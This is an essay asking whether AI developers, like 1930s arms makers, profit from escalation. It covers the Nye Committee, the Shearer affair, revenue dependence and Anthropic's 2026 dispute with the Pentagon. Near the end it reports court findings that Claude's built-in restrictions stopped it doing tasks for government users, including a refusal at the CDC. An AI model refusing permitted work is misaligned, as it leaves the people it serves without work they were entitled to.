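# Why AI developers' incentives may differ from those of classic arms makers

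## The charge against arms makers, and what it would mean to bring it against AI companies

The merchants-of-death thesis is the claim that private arms makers, for the sake of profit, help cause arms races and wars. An arms maker here means a company whose main business is selling weapons and military services to governments. The thesis became popular in Europe and the United States in the early 1930s, when many people saw the First World War as a slaughter that had made a few companies rich. Critics now similarly accuse the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) of talking up the rivalry between the United States and China because they stand to gain from it. But AI companies have different customers from arms makers, and may want different things from governments. How much that matters depends on which parts of the old accusation rested on who the customers were.

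In 1934 H. C. Engelbrecht and F. C. Hanighen published *Merchants of Death*, an exposé of the arms trade, and that September the US Senate opened an inquiry. Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota who opposed American involvement in foreign wars, chaired the seven-member special committee. He promised that the inquiry would reveal war as "a matter of profit for the few". According to a short account by the Senate's historians, also titled *Merchants of Death*, the committee held 93 hearings over 18 months, questioned more than 200 witnesses and found little hard evidence of an active conspiracy among arms makers. The Senate cut off the committee's funding early in 1936, after Nye accused the late President Woodrow Wilson of withholding information from Congress before the United States entered the First World War. The members split four to three on whether to nationalise the industry,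 as the Press Association's *MUNITION MAKERS* reported that April, but they agreed on a long list of findings about how the companies behaved. Historians still dispute how far arms makers helped to cause either world war.

### The four charges

Critics of the period often combined accusations that need separate evidence. Four common ones were that arms makers spread war scares, sold to both sides of a quarrel, bought influence over officials and sabotaged disarmament. Some of the evidence in circulation was poor. For example, a widely read pamphlet listed six conclusions against private arms making that a League of Nations commission had supposedly reached in 1921. According to Hansard (1934), the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, told Parliament that the commission had set out considerations on both sides and reached no final conclusion. The Senate's committee had better evidence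 because it could quote the companies' own letters.

On war scares, the Nye Committee (1936) reported that while Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill, the president of the Bath Iron Works, a Maine shipyard, asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a story about a Japanese threat. The paper that first ran the story had already thoroughly discredited its source. Earlier, before the Washington disarmament conference of 1921-22, an agent of the chemical company du Pont wrote press stories under an assumed name, as part of an effort to persuade Americans that Britain and France were building great poison-gas factories. The American chemical industry was then campaigning for high tariffs on grounds of national defence. So a foreign threat could already help a company get something other than weapons orders from lawmakers.

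The clearest evidence of selling to both sides came from China. A Boeing agent sold ten aircraft to the government in Canton, a rival of the recognised government in Nanking, and reported that the deal was "quite a stimulant to the sale up here", meaning in Nanking. The company replied that the Canton sale was worth closing if only for its effect on the other customer. During the dispute between Colombia and Peru over the town of Leticia, arms companies told each government what the other proposed to buy.

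As for influence, the committee found that almost every American company it investigated had at times won foreign business by what was in effect bribery. It acknowledged that agents in the field did the bribing and that some heads of companies apparently did not know. The companies' relations with officials at home were closer and more mutual. They pressed the War Department to let them export the newest American designs and usually got their way, partly because the department wanted them to still be in business when the next war came.

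The committee was harshest on disarmament. It found no record of any munitions company helping any proposal to limit arms, and a record of some companies opposing almost all such proposals. Electric Boat supplied submarines to Peru, and Vickers-Armstrong supplied Chile. When the two countries settled a territorial dispute peacefully, an Electric Boat vice president wrote to a colleague at Vickers-Armstrong to complain of "the pernicious activities of our State Department".

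This evidence is damning about arms makers' conduct, but it is much weaker as proof that they cause wars. The committee conceded that its evidence did not show wars starting "solely because of the activities of munitions makers", and added that wars rarely have one cause. It also found that many of the largest suppliers to the US Army and Navy, including General Electric and du Pont, mainly made civilian goods, so even in 1936 the industry did not live wholly off war orders.

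### William Shearer at Geneva

The best-known case of alleged sabotage concerns the Geneva naval conference of 1927. The United States, Britain and Japan met that June to extend the Washington agreements' limits on battleships and aircraft carriers to smaller warships, above all cruisers. According to *Peace And Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994), a history of naval arms control between the wars, American shipbuilders' orders had fallen sharply in 1926, and they calculated that limits on cruisers might cost them as much as $54 million. In March 1927, executives of the shipbuilders Bethlehem and New York Shipbuilding hired William Shearer, a publicist who campaigned for a bigger navy. A third company, Newport News, shared the cost.

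Shearer went to Geneva with press credentials from the New York Daily News. He circulated daily bulletins against the British and gave reporters tables of gun calibres and tonnages, which he took from a booklet by the US Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers. British delegates suspected that he was working for American steel interests and sent to Scotland Yard for his file. On August 4 the conference broke up without a treaty. Shearer took the credit, according to Time's *ARMY & NAVY*, and soon handed out anti-British pamphlets in Washington in support of a bill to build 15 cruisers.

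The affair became public in 1929 because Shearer sued the three companies for $257,655 in back pay, saying that he had spent large sums to "break up" the conference, as Time's *National Affairs* reported. The president was by then preparing new naval talks with Britain. Hoover (1929), in *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction*, called on the companies to explain themselves and objected to firms with a stake in naval contracts secretly trying to influence public opinion. The president of Bethlehem Steel answered that a manager had joined the other yards in hiring Shearer as an "observer", for $25,000 between them, and that the propaganda was Shearer's own idea. The head of New York Shipbuilding told a Senate inquiry that the three companies had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all and had not authorised him to enter the cruiser dispute, the Australian Press Association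 reported. Shearer told the same inquiry that he did not claim to have broken up the conference, according to the Australian Press Association's *NAVAL PROPAGANDIST*. None of these accounts is strong evidence on its own, because Shearer had reason to exaggerate his services when suing for his fee, and the companies had reason to play them down.

Fanning thinks Shearer made very little difference. He learned little of importance in Geneva, and French journalists got the biggest leak of the conference. A State Department investigation found that he had little influence on the American delegates. The governments had their own disagreements. The British wanted 70 cruisers, most of them light, while the Americans wanted a lower ceiling on total tonnage and the freedom to build large cruisers with eight-inch guns. Neither President Calvin Coolidge nor the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin,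 cared enough about a treaty to force a compromise, and an American admiral told a colleague that "we could quite well afford to break up the conference". *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* likewise traces the immediate failure to the cruiser dispute.

The shipbuilders avoided a treaty that would have cut into cruiser orders, which the Nye Committee valued at $53,744,000. But the exposure of Shearer then turned many editors and members of Congress against the arms builders just as the president was seeking support for another conference, which produced a naval treaty in London in 1930.

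### From customers to a rival's response

The merchants-of-death thesis can be written as a chain of four links, and the Shearer affair shows what each would require.

1. **Customers shape interests.** The US Navy bought cruisers, so the shipyards had an interest in the Navy ordering more of them.
2. **Interests shape conduct.** Three shipyards paid a campaigner for a bigger navy to attend a conference that might have cut their orders.
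3. **Conduct shapes government policy.** Shearer's work would have had to harden the American position, or at least make a compromise harder to reach. On Fanning's account it hardly did either.
4. **Policy shapes the rival's response.** Britain or Japan would then have had to react to the harder American line, for instance by building more ships.

AI companies get most of their money from private customers, which is the usual reason for thinking that the old charge does not fit them. That difference directly changes only how a company's customers shape its interests. A company with less to gain from military orders may also behave differently, and so affect policy differently. But a company can have an interest in hostility that has nothing to do with its customers. The chemical companies wanted a tariff, and an AI company might want looser regulation or rules that keep advanced chips from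 a foreign competitor. Revenue is also a poor guide to how closely officials listen to a company, and a worse one to how the government in Beijing interprets American policy. A company could in principle influence policy more than the shipyards did, even if it sold nothing to any army.

The four charges would also need to be adapted to AI companies. A war scare is a form of threat inflation, or presenting a foreign threat as greater than the evidence supports, and critics look for it in the companies' statements about a race with China. Selling to both sides would mean supplying AI to rival states. Influence would more often mean lobbying and political donations than bribes. Sabotaging disarmament would mean working against agreements to limit AI. Unlike a cruiser, an AI model is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so the chemical industry may be a better precedent.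 The Nye Committee found that commercial chemical plants were very important for making explosives and gas, that most large industrial nations protected their chemical companies for the sake of defence, and that nobody had yet brought this military resource under effective control.

### What counts as driving escalation

Escalation means a worsening of relations between states, and it has three steps: a government adopts a more hostile policy, such as an embargo; states begin a competitive military build-up, in which each buys weapons because the other does; and the risk of war rises. One step can lead to the next, but escalation may stop at an embargo, and a build-up may end in a treaty. After the First World War, Chile bought a considerable battle fleet from Vickers, which alarmed Brazil, Argentina and Peru. The Nye Committee recorded that an American administration then cancelled a US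 Navy offer to sell destroyers to Peru, because the sale might have encouraged a war with Chile.

Wanting escalation, profiting from it and causing it are different things, and the committee's files include cases of one without another. The president of Electric Boat wrote that the arms Peru hoped to buy would not ensure victory and would tend to bring the conflict to a head. The company sold them anyway. Nothing in the letter suggests that he wanted a war, but the sale may have made one more likely. A salesman for another company, Federal Laboratories, wrote that "the unsettled condition in South America has been a great thing for me". He was profiting from unrest that he may not have helped cause. The shipbuilders who hired Shearer had a motive for escalation and kept their orders, but if Fanning is right, they had almost no effect.

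An actor is a driver of escalation, then, if the escalation would have been smaller without its conduct, whether or not it wanted that result. It need not be the main cause. This test is hard to apply because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Electric Boat had refused Peru's order, a competitor might have filled it, and the refusal would have changed nothing even though the industry as a whole was contributing to the build-up. Similarly, if one AI company stopped warning about China while its competitors continued, policy might not change.

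### Which companies count as AI developers

An AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models, which can write text and code and carry out tasks for many kinds of customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American examples, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese ones.

Chip makers such as Nvidia, which sell the processors that AI models run on, should be considered separately because their interests can conflict with those of AI developers. One example is export controls, which ban sales of a technology abroad or require a license for them. When the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, an American chip maker loses customers, while an American AI developer may face weaker competitors.

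Defence-technology firms also differ from AI developers, because military and security customers are central to their business. Anduril makes drones and other weapons, and Palantir sells data software to armed forces and intelligence agencies as well as to private companies. Both use AI, but their customers make them much more like the arms makers of the 1930s. Counting them as AI developers would make the developers look more dependent on governments than they are. The categories overlap, since Google designs chips as well as models, and an AI developer can sell to an army too. In such cases it helps to ask which part of the business gives the company its interest in the policy at hand.

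## Who pays: government and private customers of arms makers and AI developers

The simplest clue to a company's interests is who pays it. Revenue dependence is the share of a company's income that comes from one kind of customer, here governments and their armed forces. A fall in military budgets will badly hurt a company that earns 90% of its income from armed forces but hardly affect one that earns 1% from them.

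There are three ways to measure that share, and they can give very different answers:

- **Share of present revenue** is this year's government sales divided by this year's total sales.
- **Share of growth** is the rise in government sales divided by the rise in total sales.
- **Share of expected future revenue** is the part of later years' income that managers and investors think governments will provide.

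If a company's sales grow from $10 billion to $11 billion, and its government sales grow from $0.1 billion to $0.6 billion, governments provide about 5% of its present revenue but half of its growth. Its managers may reasonably expect governments to provide a much larger share of revenue in future. Expected revenue is harder to measure than present revenue or growth because it rests on forecasts, but it may influence a company's conduct most, since companies invest and lobby with later years in mind.

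### Arms makers

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) ranks arms companies every year. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Guiberteau Ricard, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined arms revenues of the 100 largest at $766 billion in 2025. That was 7.7% more than in 2024 after inflation, and the most SIPRI has recorded. The ten largest companies took 47% of the total. Lockheed Martin, the American maker of the F-35 fighter, came first with $68.3 billion.

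Wars and threats bring in much of this money. Guiberteau Ricard and colleagues attribute the rise to demand since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and makers of ammunition, missiles and armoured vehicles had some of the largest increases. The previous year's edition, *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2024*, by Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues, gives more direct examples. Just over half of the arms revenues of the Czech company Czechoslovak Group were linked in some way to Ukraine, and those revenues almost tripled in a year. After Iran's missile attacks on Israel in April and October 2024, demand for the Israeli company Rafael's missile defences reached unprecedented levels. These examples show that the companies' income rises when relations between states get worse, which is where the merchants-of-death thesis starts, but they don't suggest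 that the companies caused the wars.

Depending on governments can also reduce arms makers' revenues. The arms revenues of China's largest arms companies fell by 10% in 2024 because corruption allegations led to delays and reviews of military contracts. Those of NORINCO, which makes tanks and other land weapons, fell by 31%.

Lockheed Martin earned 91% of its revenue from arms in 2024, Northrop Grumman 92% and Britain's BAE Systems 95%. Some other very large arms suppliers depend much less on arms sales. The share was 54% at RTX, which also makes civilian aircraft engines, and 46% at Boeing, the world's sixth-largest arms company that year.

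These percentages are less precise than they look. SIPRI counts sales to armed forces, at home or abroad, of goods and services designed specifically for military purposes. It leaves out general-purpose goods such as fuel and office equipment. As Scarazzato and colleagues acknowledge, there is no agreed definition of arms sales, so SIPRI sometimes uses the revenue a company reports for its defence business and sometimes makes its own estimate. General-purpose AI is hard to classify this way because an army might use the same model to choose targets and to summarise personnel files, and it isn't obvious how much of the bill SIPRI should count as arms revenue.

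### Anthropic's public-sector revenue

Among AI developers, Anthropic offers the most detailed evidence because of a lawsuit and a share offering. In March 2026, while challenging the US government's decision to treat it as a security risk, the company told a court that it had expected more than $500 million of yearly revenue from the public sector in 2026. Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation* reports from the same filings that Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in yearly recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts.

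AI companies grow so fast that they usually report a run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue multiplied up to a year. Anthropic's was $14 billion in mid-February, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and had passed $19 billion by early March, according to Crypto News Navigator. By the end of October it was about $81 billion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reported from the company's own filing. Dividing the expected public-sector revenue by the March and October figures gives:

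- March: $0.5 billion ÷ $19 billion = 2.6%
- October: $0.5 billion ÷ $81 billion = 0.6%

The fall between the two dates comes entirely from growth in total revenue, because the $500 million forecast is the same both times. A run rate also isn't what the company actually earned over a year. The best starting point for that is the $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, took from the company's prospectus. Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, which brings the nine-month total to $33.1 billion. If revenue only holds at October's pace, the last quarter will add about $20 billion, for a full-year total of roughly $53 billion. The expected public-sector revenue would be about 1% of that.

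The table compares this estimate with 2024 figures for three arms makers. Those figures are in 2024 dollars and come from Scarazzato and colleagues.

| Company | Military or public-sector customers | All other sales | Military or public-sector share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $64.7 billion | $6.4 billion | 91% |
| Northrop Grumman | $37.9 billion | $3.2 billion | 92% |
| RTX | $43.6 billion | $37.1 billion | 54% |
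| Anthropic (2026, part forecast) | $0.5 billion | about $53 billion | about 1% |

Anthropic's figure covers the whole public sector, including customers with no military role, whereas the arms makers' figures cover only military goods and services. Some of the arms makers' other sales may also have gone to civilian government agencies. Both differences make the table understate how much more the arms makers depend on government customers than Anthropic does. The part of Anthropic's figure tied to the Defense Department, $150 million, is 0.8% of its March run rate and 0.2% of its October run rate.

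The $500 million figure is open to doubt. Anthropic gave it in a lawsuit arguing that the government's actions would seriously harm the company, so it had a reason not to understate the lost business. The figure was also a forecast of what the company would have earned without the dispute. The department said that by June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). Actual public-sector revenue in 2026 is therefore probably below the forecast, unless civilian agencies or other governments made up the difference.

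Counting only direct public-sector sales could also understate Anthropic's military revenue, because some military money may reach it through private companies. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Defence contractors also use its models in their own work. Palantir, for instance, agreed in 2024 to offer Anthropic's models to American defence and intelligence agencies. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, warned in the March filings that the company could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and others who depend on the Defense Department.

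Still, only a very large error would make Anthropic's customer base resemble Lockheed Martin's. Anthropic depends far more on big private customers, and the top five provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, which is several times what it expected from the whole public sector.

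Government business also made up little of the company's growth, although it was growing very quickly before the dispute. According to Ramasamy, the public-sector run rate rose fourfold between December 2025 and January 2026. That growth started from a small base. The company's total run rate rose by about $62 billion between early March and the end of October. Even if all of the expected $500 million in public-sector business had been new in those months, it would have made up less than 1% of the increase. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), the total run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone, twenty times the public-sector forecast for a whole year.

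### OpenAI and Google

The evidence for OpenAI and Google is rougher, mainly upper limits on contracts. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anthropic's, which the government later cancelled, is the $200 million contract mentioned in *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon* (Minevich, 2026). OpenAI announced in January 2026 that its run rate had passed $20 billion. If the department had paid OpenAI the full $200 million in a single year, that would have been at most 1% of the run rate.

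The share is even smaller for Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported more than $400 billion of revenue for 2025, most of it from advertising, so $200 million would be about 0.05%. Google also sells cloud computing to the military. In 2022 the Defense Department chose it, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, for contracts worth up to $9 billion in total over several years. Even if Google had received all of that in one year, it would have equaled little more than 2% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. These limits exclude sales to other agencies and any contracts the companies have won since, so they are not estimates of total government revenue. But Google would need much larger government contracts before its income depended on them.

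An Alphabet manager whose division sells to the armed forces may lobby hard for military spending, however small the division is compared with advertising. The same is true of Anthropic's public-sector team, or of any large company with a specialised military unit. Earning a low share of revenue from military orders weakens a company's overall interest in them but doesn't remove it.

### Du Pont: a mostly civilian merchant of death

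Du Pont is the strongest precedent against treating private customers as enough to distinguish AI developers from classic arms makers. The company, a major supplier of explosives in the First World War, mainly made civilian goods by the 1930s, but critics still counted it among the "merchants of death".

One reason is that the critics looked beyond du Pont's current revenue to what it had earned from one war and might earn from another. A chemical company can have a small share of military sales in peacetime and a very large one in wartime, because the same plants and skills serve both. Military sales made up a small share of du Pont's revenue at the time, but their share of its expected revenue depended heavily on whether there would be another war.

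General Electric was another mainly civilian supplier in the 1930s. Its modern successor, GE Aerospace, earned 13% of its revenue from arms in 2024 and was the 33rd-largest arms company in the world, according to SIPRI's ranking. Airbus, at 18%, was 13th. A company that earns only a small share of its revenue from arms can therefore still be one of the largest arms makers if its total revenue is large enough.

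AI developers are still minor suppliers by that absolute measure, though this could change quickly. The last company in SIPRI's ranking of the 100 largest arms companies for 2024 had arms revenues of about $1.1 billion. That is roughly twice what Anthropic expected from the entire public sector, but only 1.3% of its October run rate. An AI developer could therefore join the ranking while private customers still provided more than 98% of its income. It would be much more important to the armed forces, though hardly more dependent on them for revenue.

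### Palantir and Anduril

The two AI-focused companies that entered SIPRI's top 100 for the first time in 2025, Anduril and Palantir, were also its fastest growers, according to SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026). Anduril's arms revenues rose by 115% to $2.0 billion, ranking it 80th, and Palantir's rose by 67% to $1.4 billion, ranking it 93rd.

Anduril and Palantir both sell products that armed forces use in combat or in planning it. Anduril signed a five-year, $1.1 billion contract with the Australian navy in 2025 to develop autonomous undersea vehicles. Palantir received a $795 million increase to a contract for software that helps the US Army with command, intelligence analysis and operational decisions. ABC News' *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026) reports that from February 2026 the United States used the Maven Smart System, a Defense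 Department project involving Palantir, to identify targets in strikes against Iran.

Anduril is easy to compare with the old arms makers, but Palantir is a less clear case. It reported total revenue of about $4.5 billion for 2025, so the $1.4 billion that SIPRI counts as arms revenue is a little under a third. Governments of all kinds provided somewhat more than half. The difference presumably includes work for health services and other civilian agencies, so Palantir looks more dependent on the state if we count all its government customers than if we count only armies. On either measure, it depends on the state far more than Anthropic does.

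These companies are good evidence that selling AI can create the same interests as selling submarines, but they are defence-technology firms, so we can infer little from them about AI developers. They are also still small. Their combined arms revenues were less than 0.5% of the top 100's total and accounted for about 3% of its growth in 2025. European companies, which mostly sell conventional weapons, contributed far more to that growth.

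If military demand for AI keeps growing, companies like these may take most of it. AI developers might then continue to supply these companies, with small direct sales to governments and a larger indirect interest in military budgets. They might instead compete for the contracts themselves, and we cannot tell from last year's sales which they will do.

### SpaceX

SpaceX fits the categories worst because it launches satellites for the US military and also owns the AI developer xAI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. Scarazzato and colleagues estimated its arms revenues at $1.8 billion in 2024, double the year before. They marked that estimate as highly uncertain and gave no total revenue, so their figures don't show what share of SpaceX's revenue was military. The estimate also dates from before SpaceX owned xAI.

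A military share for the combined company would not settle the question, because SpaceX also sells launches and satellite internet to private customers, and the share could fall simply because more households bought satellite internet. It matters more that the same management now has an interest in both military contracts and the success of an AI model. It could use good relations with the Defense Department in one business to help the other, and it has a reason to support military spending that Anthropic mostly lacks. When SpaceX's leaders talk about AI and national security, it will often be impossible to tell which business they have in mind.

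*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that SpaceX is among the companies that supply Anthropic with computing capacity. Anthropic is therefore paying a military contractor that is also its competitor. This doesn't give Anthropic a share in SpaceX's military profits, but it means the two industries are less separate than a list of customers would suggest.

### Investors who own both

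Some investors own shares in both AI developers and defence companies. Founders Fund, a venture capital firm co-founded by Peter Thiel, is a major backer of Anduril and was among the lead investors in Anthropic's February 2026 fundraising. Thiel also co-founded Palantir. Ordinary index funds also hold both kinds of company, since they buy shares across the whole stock market.

An investor with stakes in both an arms maker and an AI developer could profit from military spending even if the AI developer sold nothing to an army. But this would change the developer's behaviour only if the investor had both a reason to push it towards escalation and the power to do so.

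An investor that owns shares in both AI developers and arms makers may have much more money in AI. Tully reports that investors were expected to value Anthropic at between $1.8 trillion and $2 trillion when it went public. If a serious conflict disrupted the supply of chips or frightened off private customers, such an investor could easily lose more on its AI shares than it gained from new weapons orders. The balance might be different for an investor with a large stake in Anduril and a small one in Anthropic, or for one that expected military spending to rise without a war.

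Investors' power varies from company to company. According to Nolan, Anthropic's seven co-founders keep firm control through a special share structure, so outside shareholders cannot easily outvote them. Investors can still have influence by offering or withholding money, but at the time of the filing Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments and did not urgently need any one backer's money. Shared ownership is therefore a reason to look closely at what particular investors ask for, but without evidence that they have asked for anything, it does not make an AI developer's interests the same as an arms maker's.

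### How dependence could change

The military share of a company's revenue can change quickly. Rheinmetall, the German maker of tanks and ammunition, earned 78% of its revenue from arms in 2024 and 100% in 2025, because it had sold its civilian businesses or converted them to arms production. At Diehl, another German company, the share almost tripled over a decade. Nan Tian, who directs SIPRI's work on arms production, thinks high demand for arms and the growing military role of AI are drawing more companies that do mainly civilian work into defence.

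If private demand fell, a government offering a multi-year contract could become a very attractive customer for Anthropic, because its bills are much more fixed than its revenue. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage-based sales supplied 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 and that much of its revenue has no long-term commitment behind it. By November, according to EconoTimes, the company had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expected to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030.

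But military orders alone seem unlikely to replace private customers, because the sums involved are so large. The public sector would have to spend about $8 billion a year with Anthropic to provide even a tenth of the company's October run rate. That is sixteen times the forecast and four times Anduril's total arms revenues in 2025. To depend on governments as much as Lockheed Martin does, Anthropic would need about $74 billion a year from them at that run rate, which is more than Lockheed Martin earns from arms.

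AI developers' dependence on government customers could rise more easily if private revenue collapsed, or if armed forces began to spend as much on AI as they now do on aircraft and ships. Neither has happened, but a company that expects either may start acting on that expectation years before it receives any government money.

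## What a government can do to an AI company that hardly needs its contracts

State leverage is everything a government can do to help or harm a company, and governments can do this in many ways besides buying from it. A government may therefore have considerable leverage over a company even if the public sector provides only about 1% of its revenue.

A government has four main ways to influence an AI developer. It can buy the company's products or stop buying them. It can give the company a legal label that scares off other customers. It can use export rules to decide who may use the products. And it can help or obstruct the company in getting chips, land for data centres and connections to the electricity grid. Only the first of these gets weaker as the government's share of the company's revenue falls. A ban on foreign users, for example, can badly hurt a company that has never sold anything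 to its own government.

In 2026 the US government used the first three channels against Anthropic. If other companies had obeyed one of the government's orders literally, Anthropic would also have lost its supply of chips.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of the case. Anthropic's rules for the military were already looser than its rules for the public, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what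 the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. Anthropic was still willing to work for the armed forces, and Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* notes that the military had used its models in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

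On February 24, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for companies from hostile countries, and would stop other agencies and the department's partners from working with it. Or he might obtain Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence. The two threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too risky for the military to use and the second implied that it was essential to the military.

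Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Within hours, the department had another supplier, as OpenAI signed the deal that Anthropic had turned down. In an internal memo that soon leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

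### From $150 million to billions

Anthropic expected to lose only a little over $150 million of yearly revenue from the Defense Department. Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic was much more dangerous. As Axios pointed out, Nvidia does business with the military and also sells Anthropic the chips Anthropic needs to survive, so the order, taken at face value, would have forced Nvidia to stop selling them. The same reasoning applies to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also have military contracts and run the online marketplaces that bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

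The formal designation, which reached Anthropic on March 4, was narrower, excluding the company from government purchases for national security systems. But the announcements had also worried customers with no military role. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

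Anthropic feared that the full set of measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That is more than ten times the direct loss. Like the company's other forecasts in the lawsuit, this one may be too high, but the mechanism is plausible. A business that earns a lot from government work may switch AI suppliers rather than put that work at risk.

Anthropic nevertheless grew quickly. According to Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*, its run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by mid-April. More than $11 billion of that increase came after early March, over seventy times the Defense Department revenue it expected to lose. Some consumers seem to have rewarded it for refusing. When OpenAI announced its own deal, ChatGPT uninstalls jumped by 295% in a day, and Claude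 downloads rose by 51% over the same weekend. But most of the new revenue came from businesses, so public sympathy probably explains little of it.

This growth doesn't show the measures were harmless, because a federal court suspended most of them on March 26, less than a month after Trump and Hegseth announced them. Nobody knows what a year of the full boycott would have done. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The company could have lost that much and still grown, because demand for its models was rising so fast.

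### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. The cases have so far had opposite results.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court (Judge Rita Lin) | Federal appeals court (three judges) |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
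| Other measures at issue | Trump's ban for all agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| First decision | Suspended the measures on March 26 | Refused to suspend the designation on April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the government, September 25, by two votes to one |

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Much of her evidence came from the government's own conduct. The whole justification for the designation was a four-page memo in which an official, Emil Michael, complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "we are very close here". In April, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin accepted that the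 department could choose any AI supplier it liked, but not that it could make its contractors boycott Anthropic in work unrelated to sensitive military systems.

The majority in Washington took the military's worries more seriously. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Katsas also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company favoured more AI regulation. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) records that the third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

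The two courts disagreed partly about how the technology works. Lin considered a case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which Claude had refused a government user's requests. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The version for national security users has a monitoring system that cannot block anything. If Lin is right, Anthropic could at most have sued the department for breaking the contract. The other court's majority thought that a supplier with moral objections might also build those objections into its software, which could make a military operation fail.

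Thayer (2026) defends the government's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic's lawyer answered this kind of argument in the Washington case by saying that the government can simply not buy the model if it doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Not buying the model doesn't fully address the military's concern, because contractors could still build Claude into the products they sell to the military, and the designation was arguably the department's best tool for preventing that. But this concern cannot justify banning all commercial activity with the company.

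On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for basing key parts of its reading of the law on a dictionary when Congress's words suggest that lawmakers had other threats in mind. The full court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Axios expected the government to appeal in the San Francisco case (*Judge blocks Pentagon's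 Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

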